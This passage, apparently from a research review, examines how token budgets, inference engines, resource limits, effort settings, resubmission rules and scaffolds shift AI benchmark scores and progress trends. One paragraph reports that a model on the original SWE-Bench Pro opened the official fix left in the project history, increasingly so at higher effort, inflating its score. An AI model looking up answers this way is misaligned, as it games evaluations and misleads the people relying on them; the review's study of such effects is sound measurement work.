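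Output limits can greatly reduce a model's score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the small model Qwen3-8B on the school math problems of GSM8K and changed only the number of tokens it could generate. It scored 0.08% with 8 tokens, 52% with 256, 92% with 512 and 93% with 1,024. The 256-token limit cut off 59% of the answers. A limit that is ample for an older model may cut off a newer one that reasons for longer, so keeping the same limit for years can make progress look slower than it is.

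Unlike rounding errors, most provider faults lower scores. If a share e of requests fails regardless of difficulty, a model that would have scored p scores (1 − e) × p. The faults also affect some models more than others. Epoch AI found that providers served GLM-4.6, then a recent model, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. It also noted that many new models launch with bugs that developers and providers fix over time.

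Suppose a new model would solve 70% of a benchmark's questions, but 10% of its requests fail in the first weeks. It scores 63% at release and 70% after the repairs, so it seems to have improved by 7 points even though its weights haven't changed. The effect on a trend depends on when testers collect the scores. If they test every model at release and the failure rate stays the same, the whole trend line is a tenth too low, and its slope in points is a tenth too shallow. If they retest the older models after the repairs but have only release-week scores for the newest, the line flattens at its end, where a forecaster would look for signs of a slowdown.

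### Interfaces and engines

The programming interface can affect benchmark scores even when it works correctly. Most providers support OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which makes it convenient for testing many models. According to figures that Epoch AI collected from developers, OpenAI's newer Responses interface improves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. MiniMax reported a gain of 23 points from its own interface on tau-bench, where the model interacts with a user simulated by a second language model. A likely reason is that the newer interfaces return the model's earlier reasoning to it at each step. Both companies have an interest in promoting their own interfaces, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

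Interfaces are a plausible cause of a change in a trend's slope, because developers build them for their newer models, so the interface changes along with the release date.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, isolated the effect of the inference engine on benchmark scores. They ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using five engines and a reference implementation, with the same weights, prompts, hardware and greedy decoding. Across the twenty pairs of model and benchmark, the median gap between the best and worst engine was 3.3 points. The gap was largest, at 16.6 points, for a distilled DeepSeek model on GSM8K. The model scored 78.5% with the reference implementation and 61.9% with the popular engine Ollama.

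Most of that large gap came from defaults that a user can correct. Ollama penalised repeated tokens, which is a poor default for mathematics because solutions have to repeat numbers and symbols. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also put an extra marker at the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points in a separate test. The remaining numerical differences changed some scores by up to 3.5 points, but no single optimisation consistently helped or hurt.

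These numerical differences therefore mostly add noise to a trend, whereas a bad default can change its slope if engines fix such defaults over the years, or if they lower newer models' scores more. It is hard to check which engine produced an older score. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 recent papers that ran language models locally and released no code, and only 36% of them named the engine.

### Memory and time limits

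Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that run commands on a computer, recommends memory and processing power for each task, but testers enforce these recommendations differently. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Gian Segato of Anthropic reports testing the same model and scaffold on the same tasks at six levels of strictness. At the strictest level, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory, and infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts. That figure fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% with no cap.

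The success rate hardly changed between the strictest level and three times the resources, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. It rose by almost 4 points between three times the resources and no cap, for a total gain of 6. Above three times the resources, the extra memory made the benchmark easier. For example, on a task about fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing large data-analysis packages. This works on a machine with plenty of memory, but a small one runs out during the installation, and only an agent that writes the mathematics from scratch can succeed. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the usual amount added only 1.5 points.

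Limits like these can distort a trend if they loosen over time, as they have on Terminal-Bench. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported changes to 28 tasks for version 2.1, including eight that had provided too few resources for at least one valid solution. Some tasks that no agent had solved became solvable. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Segato's method to set new limits and gave agents eight hours for every task. Leading models now rarely run out of time, but the new version also removed some tasks that the latest models always solved, which lowers scores.

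The maintainers now number versions so that such breaks are visible. When the first number changes, testers must rerun the models. When the second changes, they only need to regrade the old answers, and when the third changes, the old scores are still valid.

### Picking the best run

Noise does not bias scores up or down on average unless someone selects among the results. Suppose a tester tries several equally good temperatures or prompts, runs each one once, and publishes the highest score. If the noise is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the published score will on average be too high by a fixed multiple of σ.

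| Settings tried | Expected excess | With 2 points of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03σ | 2.1 points |
| 8 | 1.42σ | 2.8 points |
| 16 | 1.77σ | 3.5 points |

A tester who tries eight settings and reports the best score gains an average of 2.8 points from luck alone if the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. This differs from giving a model several attempts at each task, which can help it solve more of them. The gain from luck is much larger on a small benchmark. The DeepSeek model that averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds, so the best of eight runs would average about 35.5%, close to the 37.0% that DeepScaleR averaged after additional training.

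The excess distorts a comparison when one side gets more tries than the other. A team that tunes its new model over 16 settings and runs the old one once gives the new model a 3.5-point advantage. In a long trend, a constant number of tries raises all scores by about the same amount, so it does not change the slope. If testers went from 4 settings to 16 over several years, the excess would grow by only 1.5 points, as long as the noise stayed at 2 points.

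Trying several settings is still reasonable, because some models need a different temperature, as DeepSWE did. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature and top-p for each model and keeping them fixed across tasks. To keep luck out of the score, a tester can choose the setting on one group of questions and publish the average of several new runs on another.

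## Token budgets and repeated attempts

The token budget is more likely to distort a trend than most of the settings in the last section, because testers have kept raising it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) collected testers' published limits in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, the limit rose a hundredfold in a year, from 10,000 tokens in November 2024 to 100,000 in March 2025 and 1 million by November 2025.

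Extra tokens can raise a score in several ways. With a larger budget, a model repairing a function that crashes on empty files can reason for longer before it edits anything. It can also make more tool calls to open more files, run the tests and fix what fails. A long session eventually fills the context window, the most text the model can take in at once. The scaffold can then continue the session by replacing the older part of the transcript with a summary the model writes, a step called compaction. If the rules allow it, the model can submit a repair and later a different one. A tester can also run separate attempts in parallel and keep the best.

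### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model solves a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because the task stays unsolved only if all k attempts fail. With p = 0.3 and k = 5, all five fail with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the chance of at least one success is 83%. Testers call the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts pass@k.

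Scores on real benchmarks rarely rise this much, because a model that scores 30% almost never has a 30% chance on every task. If it always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the others, five attempts still score 30%. If it has a 50% chance on half of the tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, it also averages 30% on one attempt. Five attempts then solve 97% of the easier half and 41% of the harder half, or 69% overall. In the LiveCodeBench study described earlier, ten attempts raised the older models' score on hard problems from 3.8% to 7.0%. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance on every problem, the score would have reached 32%.

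Attempts within one session are even less independent, since the model continues from its own earlier work. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that improve other models by training them further. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, using about 14 million extra tokens raised the score by one problem, which is within the noise. The agents had used those tokens to refine their initial strategy.

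The formula also counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, which helps users only if they have a way to identify the right attempt. A test suite can often do this for code, and a proof checker can do it for formal mathematics, but there may be no such check for a medical question. A majority vote among the attempts works only when the right answer is the most common one, which is doubtful at a success rate of 30%.

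Repeated attempts give a checker more chances to accept a wrong answer. If it accepts 5% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of ten wrong answers about 40% of the time.

### Six models with up to 30 million tokens

McFadyen and colleagues work mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Their study, published in June 2026, measured how far larger token budgets and repeated submissions raise scores when the scaffold stays the same. It covered three generations of Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026.

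Each model ran on five benchmarks in a simple scaffold that alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The benchmarks included Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many disciplines; HealthBench, which grades answers to medical conversations against physician-written rubrics; and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. The models had 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark, and could submit up to 999 answers. The scaffold compacted the transcript when it passed 130,000 tokens. A separate language model ended an attempt if it judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

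The researchers gave each model five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. With feedback, the software reported whether each submission was correct (or how many points it earned, on HealthBench), and the attempt ended once a submission was fully correct. Without feedback, the model received only a message that its answer had been saved. Across 398 tasks and six models, this came to almost 24,000 attempts.

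The main result is a cumulative success curve, which gives the score at every budget up to the limit. For attempt i, let s(i) be the best score it ever reached, which is 1 or 0 on most of the benchmarks, and let κ(i) be the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. Then

S(i, t) = s(i) if κ(i) ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

and the curve S(t) is the average over all attempts. Suppose that of five attempts, three succeed after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens and two never do. The curve is at 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 3 million and 60% for 10 million.

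The curve credits an attempt with a correct answer even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. It therefore shows what a model could achieve if someone picked the right submission. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the condition without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not fall.

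The table gives the average gain across models between a typical published budget and the full budget. HealthBench uses its own point scale.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Full budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
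| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The error margins on the two large gains are almost as large as the gains themselves. The FrontierMath result is especially uncertain because each of its 12 tasks is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is less than one and a half tasks. These problems are public, so the newer models may also have trained on some of them.

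The gain on Terminal-Bench is small partly because the comparison starts from an already large budget. The starting budget of 7.3 million tokens corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, whereas the median task allowed 15 minutes. Going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens is an increase of only 37%, so a gain of 1.3 points is equivalent to about 9 points for a tenfold increase, not far below FrontierMath. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench when they reached the limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same calculation gives about 1 point per tenfold increase, so the curve is nearly flat.

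The study also used data AISI already had from running two cybersecurity tests with feedback and similarly large budgets. One is a set of 71 short hacking tasks, on which all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. In March, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* had reported that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, and that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same logarithmic pattern there, with no plateau.

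The gain per doubling depends heavily on the benchmark, so a forecaster can't simply count the doublings and subtract a constant gain for each. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens.

### Submitting again

The published tests that state a submission rule allow one submission per attempt. In the AISI study, the best result after any number of submissions was higher than the result after the first by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on Terminal-Bench, 14.2 on HealthBench, 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam.

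The 14.4-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is consistent with the 0.3-point gain from a larger budget because nearly all of the successful resubmissions came before the model had used 16 million tokens. A tester who kept the typical budget but allowed more submissions would therefore see most of the 14.4-point gain. So two scores with the same token budget can differ a great deal if the submission rules differ.

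Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded.

Without feedback, more than nine in ten attempts ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers, except on Terminal-Bench, where the share was 66%. Most models therefore stopped producing new answers well before they used up their tokens. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, three submissions were enough for 90% of the total gain, while Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13.

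A score with feedback is more realistic for some jobs than others. A programmer can run tests after every repair, so feedback is close to normal use, but someone with a hard history question has no software to check whether the answer is right. Part of the 11.9-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam depends on such feedback. The gain beyond the typical budget was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 points without it.

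### One long session or several short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten short attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts solved it. By this measure, the short attempts did better on all five benchmarks, by about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, 6 on Terminal-Bench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 on HealthBench. They overtook the long attempt at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench, but only at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

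The HealthBench figure is probably too high. A small language model graded the answers, and the differences between its scores and those of two stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where 0.38 counted as a pass. Pass@10 needs only one passing score among ten, so errors that raise scores inflate it. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go up as often as down, but that is true of an average, not of pass@10. The same grader was far more accurate on Humanity's Last Exam, where it accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, so its errors can't explain the 19-point gain there.

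Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, found a neat standard for judging a long session. If attempts are independent, the best of n beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m), because each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best of all. The odds are n to m. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, this is a difference of

400 × log₁₀(n/m)

points. Ten times as many independent attempts are therefore always worth 400 Elo points, whatever the task. If a long session gains less than that from ten times as many tokens, the tester would do better to start again.

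Liu and colleagues tested four agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 14 open-ended problems such as packing shapes tightly, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Software scored every submission, so picking the best one was easy. Several systems gained more than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens at small budgets, but all of them gained at a lower rate at the largest budget. On the packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions gave a result 264 points better than one long session and 355 better than ten short ones, so it would win about 82% and 89% of comparisons against them, respectively.

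### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models never solved, or because it fails less often on tasks they sometimes solved. It may also need fewer tokens and so finish before the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues measured these changes separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, which excludes single lucky successes. Reliability is the share of its attempts at the tasks within its reach that succeed. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve those tasks.

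The table gives the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model for a task of average difficulty. It converts the study's regression coefficients into percentage points and percentages.

| Benchmark | Reach | Tokens per solved task | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | no clear change | +61 points |
| Short hacking tasks | +49 points | −75% | +22 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 points | −33% | +15 points |
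| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | no clear change | +22 points |
| HealthBench | +10 points | −49% | no clear change |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | −19% | +10 points |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the generations differ mainly in reach and reliability. Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five, but efficiency on only four. Where efficiency improved, the token savings were substantial, and the comparison may understate them because newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens. To check this, the researchers compared the models only on tasks that all of them could solve. Efficiency still improved on the same four benchmarks, although the saving on the hacking tasks was smaller, at about 60%.

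Gains in reach matter most for a trend because a low budget can hide them. Measured progress then depends on which budget the tester holds fixed, as in the earlier table of four invented scores, so the choice of budget also determines how much of the interaction between model and budget is counted.

The AISI data show such interactions on FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the hacking tasks, where newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens once they had begun to solve tasks. The other three benchmarks showed little or no such tendency. Longer tasks also take more tokens, which AISI's *More compute, more capability* confirms for cybersecurity and software. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's cybersecurity data, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with a limit of 2.5 million.

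A tester who used a growing budget for parallel attempts would also tend to see smaller differences between old and new models than one who used it for longer sessions. Parallel attempts helped newer models less than older ones on all five of the main benchmarks, and on FrontierMath the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Part of the smaller benefit is a ceiling effect, since newer models leave fewer tasks unsolved.

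McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report scores over a range of budgets and state their rules on submissions, feedback and parallel attempts. For trends, they recommend comparing model generations under the same rules and over the same wide range of budgets. This would be a considerable change, because 69% of the 61 published sources they reviewed gave no token limit, 77% gave no time limit and 56% didn't give the number of attempts per task. AISI now tests models at several budgets, and is trying to define the smallest budget above which further increases don't extend what a model can do.

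The advice seems sound, though the study used only one scaffold. A better scaffold might produce gains where this one levelled off, and it might help some model generations more than others.

### Effort settings

Effort settings make it easy to compare the same weights at different levels of computation. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, treats each model at each effort level as a separate test-taker and places them on one logit scale. Six models gained between 0.62 and 0.92 logits from low to high effort, about as much as the gap between two leading models.

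A similar comparison for GPT-5.4 needs more care. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, reports a shift of 7.8 points between the standard and extra-high settings, but this is not a gain on a test that Amin ran. Amin collected published scores for 34 models and fitted a line that predicts a model's score on GPQA-Diamond from its score on SWE-bench Verified:

GPQA = 0.513 × SWE + 46.4

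The 7.8 points are the change in GPT-5.4's distance from this line. Amin's data have the same SWE-bench score, 77.2%, for both settings, so the predicted GPQA score is also the same, and the change equals the difference between the two actual GPQA scores, 84.2% and 92.0%. The figure doesn't measure coding performance, and the two GPQA scores may come from testers who used different prompts.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from mid-2026, keeping the prompts and scaffold the same and changing only the effort setting. The table gives scores for five of the models at low effort and at the highest effort tested.

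| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA-Diamond | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76% → 97% | 82% → 90% | 49% → 71% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 90% → 97% | 86% → 90% | 65% → 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% → 100% | 91% → 93% | 76% → 82% |
| Inkling | 78% → 94% | 65% → 88% | 32% → 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 66% → 91% | 84% → 94% | 78% → 73% |

Among the GPT-5.6 models, the stronger ones gain less. This is partly because they start nearer to 100%, but on GPQA-Diamond the difference remains when gains are measured in logits (0.69 for Luna and 0.29 for Sol). *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) found a similar pattern in choosing which meaning a word has in a sentence, a task that leading models have almost mastered. Higher effort added 0.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.3 for the much weaker GPT-5 Nano.

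Higher effort doesn't always raise scores. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high. At extra-high, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high effort. This doesn't establish that the extra effort did harm, because each task ran only once per setting. When Sun and colleagues ran another coding benchmark four times, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce.

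Other limits can cancel the benefit of higher effort. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with company data, the GPT-6 and Claude models gained 1.9 to 11.5 points when effort rose from high to extra-high, but Qwen 3.8 Max fell from 26.3 at medium effort to 24.4 at high. Qwen has a shorter context window than the other models, and longer reasoning fills it sooner.

*Bench the Weights* (2026) gives agents 25 minutes to find faults in neural networks. It compared effort levels on only nine problems. Gemini 4 Neon scored 37% at medium effort and 25% at extra-high, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 12% at low effort to 24% at extra-high. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 49% at low, 35% at medium and 50% at extra-high, which suggests the scores are very noisy.

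The names of effort levels are also a poor guide to how much computation a model uses. *PetriBench* (2026), a set of reasoning puzzles, found that different model families often used very different numbers of tokens at similarly named settings. Comparing every model at "high" therefore does not hold inference compute fixed.

Sun and colleagues also tested a low-compute alternative to constant high effort. The model first tries a task at its lowest setting and, if an external check finds the answer wrong, tries again at the highest. This did at least as well as the highest setting alone for every model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, it raised Kimi K3's score from 73.0% to 84.3%. The comparison favors this method because it has a second attempt and a reliable checker, which the fixed setting lacks.

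More effort can also raise a score without improving problem-solving. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro leaves each software project's history in the workspace, and this can include the official repair. In a sample of 44 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the official repair on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the gain from low to extra-high effort fell from 15.9 points to zero for Sol, and from 45.5 to 9.1 for Luna. These figures are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that much of the apparent benefit of extra effort on the original version came from looking up the answers.

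## How much the scaffold changes a score

Most of the token-budget experiments used a fixed scaffold, but developers rarely keep theirs fixed. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a count of more than two releases a day for popular coding scaffolds. Estimates of a scaffold's effect on scores range from nothing measurable to 48 points, and much of that spread comes from how researchers chose their models, tasks and scaffolds.

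### What a scaffold does during one repair

Liu and Han compare three common scaffolds that would handle the earlier example, the function that crashes on empty files, differently. The instructions and tool descriptions at the start of the prompt are 16,600 tokens long in Anthropic's Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source OpenCode and only 800 in mini-SWE-agent, which is minimal by design. Claude Code and OpenCode provide separate tools for searching, reading and editing files. mini-SWE-agent provides only a command line, so the model has to write a command for every step.

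During the repair, the model's output sometimes hits the length limit for a single response and breaks off in the middle of an edit. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. Both compact a transcript that is about to outgrow the context window, but mini-SWE-agent doesn't, so its attempt ends when the window is full.

*MedicalHarness* puts the loop between model and scaffold into symbols. Slightly simplified, the scaffold builds a context c from the record s of everything so far, the model draws an action a, and the scaffold carries it out and updates the record:

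c(t) = C(s(t))
a(t) ~ π(· | c(t))
s(t+1) = U(s(t), a(t))

A stopping rule T ends the loop. The model's weights affect the loop only through π, the model's probabilities for its next action. Scaffolds differ in C, U and T, and a difference in any of these at one step can change every later step.

### The variance split

The analysis of variance in *MedicalHarness* treats a score as a sum of five terms:

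score = μ + α(model) + β(scaffold) + γ(model, scaffold) + ε

Here μ is the average of all scores, α is how far a model's average lies from μ, and β is how far a scaffold's average lies from μ. The interaction γ is what remains of a model-scaffold pair's average after subtracting the first three terms, and ε is rerun noise. The sum of the squared terms of each kind gives that kind's share of the variance.

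The scores in the invented table from earlier, 40%, 48%, 52% and 70%, average 52.5%. The two models' averages lie 8.5 points above and below that, and the two configurations' averages 6.5 points. Adding 8.5 and 6.5 to the overall average predicts 67.5% for the new model in the new configuration, which is 2.5 points too low, and the other three predictions also miss by 2.5. The squares of 8.5, 6.5 and 2.5 are 72.25, 42.25 and 6.25, so the model accounts for 60% of the variance, the configuration for 35% and the interaction for 5%. Squaring makes small effects smaller relative to large ones, which is why an interaction of 10 points accounts for only 5% of the variance.

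*MedicalHarness* ran five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and noise between reruns for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the scaffold and the interaction together accounted for 40% of the variance.

### Evidence for large effects

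Davidson and co-authors (2023) made an early estimate of how much extra training computation would produce the same gain as a scaffold or a similar improvement. According to a summary by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, some techniques matched the gain from 10 to 100 times more training computation, and an agent scaffold called LATS matched the gain from about 10 times more. Scaffolds have become much more complex since then.

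Gundlach and colleagues made a newer estimate using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both scores and costs. Their data cover 18 models, most of them run in two scaffolds per benchmark, usually a specialist scaffold for that benchmark and a generalist scaffold in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. In the most extreme cases, a model in the specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy as in the generalist one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so changing the scaffold can cut costs as much as two years of progress.

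They also found that scaffolds explain more of the variation in their data than models do. They first predicted the logit of each score from the benchmark and the log of its cost, with an adjusted R² of 0.52. Adding the scaffold's name improved this prediction more than adding the model's name did.

That comparison probably favours scaffolds. Most scaffolds in the data ran on a single benchmark, so a scaffold's term can fit the peculiarities of that benchmark, while a model gets one term for all benchmarks. Better models also tend to cost more, so controlling for cost first removes part of the difference between models. Gundlach and colleagues caution that they measured most scaffolds against one generalist scaffold, and that the same specialist scaffolds would have looked far better against one without any tools.

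The most striking gaps on the same leaderboard are on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software problems. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialist scaffold SWE-Agent and 34% in the generalist scaffold. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's scores differed by almost 48 points. A gap of 34 points is 17 of the 50 tasks, or more than three standard errors, so noise is a poor explanation. The paper also cites smaller gaps that Epoch AI reported on SWE-bench Verified, up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

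In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The first scaffold had no retries, no checks and no way to shorten the transcript. The second added retries and transcript shortening, and the third added self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state. Going from the first scaffold to the third raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the scores of GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 by 8.5 points each. Within any one scaffold, the models' scores were 2.5 to 5 points apart. The variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models.

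The ratio isn't very informative, because the researchers had picked three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard. Its size may even be mostly due to noise in the denominator. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 3.4 points on 100 tasks, or 2.4 for an average of two runs. The highest and lowest scores of three identical models would then differ by about 4 points by chance. The gains of 8.5 to 13 points are harder to dismiss and more useful than the ratio.

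### The 28-point swing on GAIA

Starace (2026) registered the hypotheses and design of *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* in advance. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered 53 easier questions and 86 harder ones in three scaffolds, with three attempts per question and reasoning switched off. The first scaffold was a plain loop of thinking and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. In the third, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out.

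On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the plain loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. This 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's service, which mostly affected the two structured scaffolds. Counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. Excluding them could inflate the structured scaffolds' scores if the fault occurred more often on hard questions, so the real gap is probably between these two figures.

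The tools differed too. The plain loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that comparisons with the plain loop therefore mix the effects of tools and structure. The two structured scaffolds work quite differently, but over both levels they helped Opus by almost the same amount, 1.20 and 1.29 logits. We would expect this if much of the gain came from the tools they share.

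### Evidence for small effects

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran the broadest comparison, with 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks and three attempts at each task. They ran each of eight models in two scaffolds, Terminus-2, which was the same for all models, and the one from the model's own developer. After adjusting for the benchmark, the gap between the best and worst models was 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 5.2 times the gap of 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds.

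Here, by contrast, the choice of models raises the ratio, since they range from Claude Opus 4.6 down to GPT-5-nano, and adding a weaker model would raise it further. Averaging also hides effects that change sign. A scaffold that adds 10 points on one benchmark and subtracts 10 on another has an average effect of zero. Each developer's scaffold ran only that developer's models, so any advantage of Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, could be general or specific to GPT models.

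*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the original benchmark's 731 tasks, then ran three open models in three scaffolds on the remaining 642.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold explains 0.3% of the variance in whether a single attempt succeeds, the model 2.7% and their interaction 0.4%. These shares are low because the task accounts for 32% of that variance and differences from one attempt to the next for 65%. Average scores still range from 92.2% to 95.2% across scaffolds, and Inkling's scores vary by up to 7.5 points with the scaffold. Of the variance among the nine scores in the table, the model accounts for about 80%, the scaffold for 9% and the interaction for 11%.

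Scores for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also had little room to vary between scaffolds, since both models solved at least 96% of the tasks in nearly every one. The scaffold had a clearer effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

Liu and Han ran the same model in the same scaffold more than once, a control that most of this literature lacks. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest usable tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and four of those models on most of the remaining tasks. On the hard tasks, the median share of outcomes that changed was 13% when they reran the same setup, 13% when they switched scaffolds, and 26% when they switched models.

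Direct comparisons of scores show whether scaffolds are equally good better than flip rates do, because a better scaffold can have the same flip rate as a rerun. Suppose a rerun turns 6.5% of tasks from failure to success and 6.5% the other way, for a total of 13%. Switching to a scaffold that solves 8% of tasks the first one failed, but fails 5% that it solved, also flips 13% of tasks, yet raises the score by 3 points. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. For single models, the data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

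Some pairings of model and scaffold did show large effects, in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks, but by less than 2 points on the larger set. OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. Costs also depended on the pairing. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in the most expensive scaffold as in the cheapest, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost only 8% more.

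### Why the estimates disagree

Sometimes a scaffold scores badly because it isn't properly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a test in which the same scaffold and model scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one. This 54-point difference is larger than any of the gaps between scaffolds described above.

Less dramatic versions seem to be common. In *MedicalHarness*, the scaffolds differed mostly in how often an attempt ended with an answer. Answer rates on two kinds of task differed by up to 54 points. On questions that the model answered in every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Dan and colleagues had to patch the benchmark's software images before two of their scaffolds would install. OpenCode's deficit with Qwen also looks like a fault of this sort, since 34 of its attempts ended with a response that hit the length limit, and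 33 of those failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit and repeated the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, a suggestive but not statistically significant gain.

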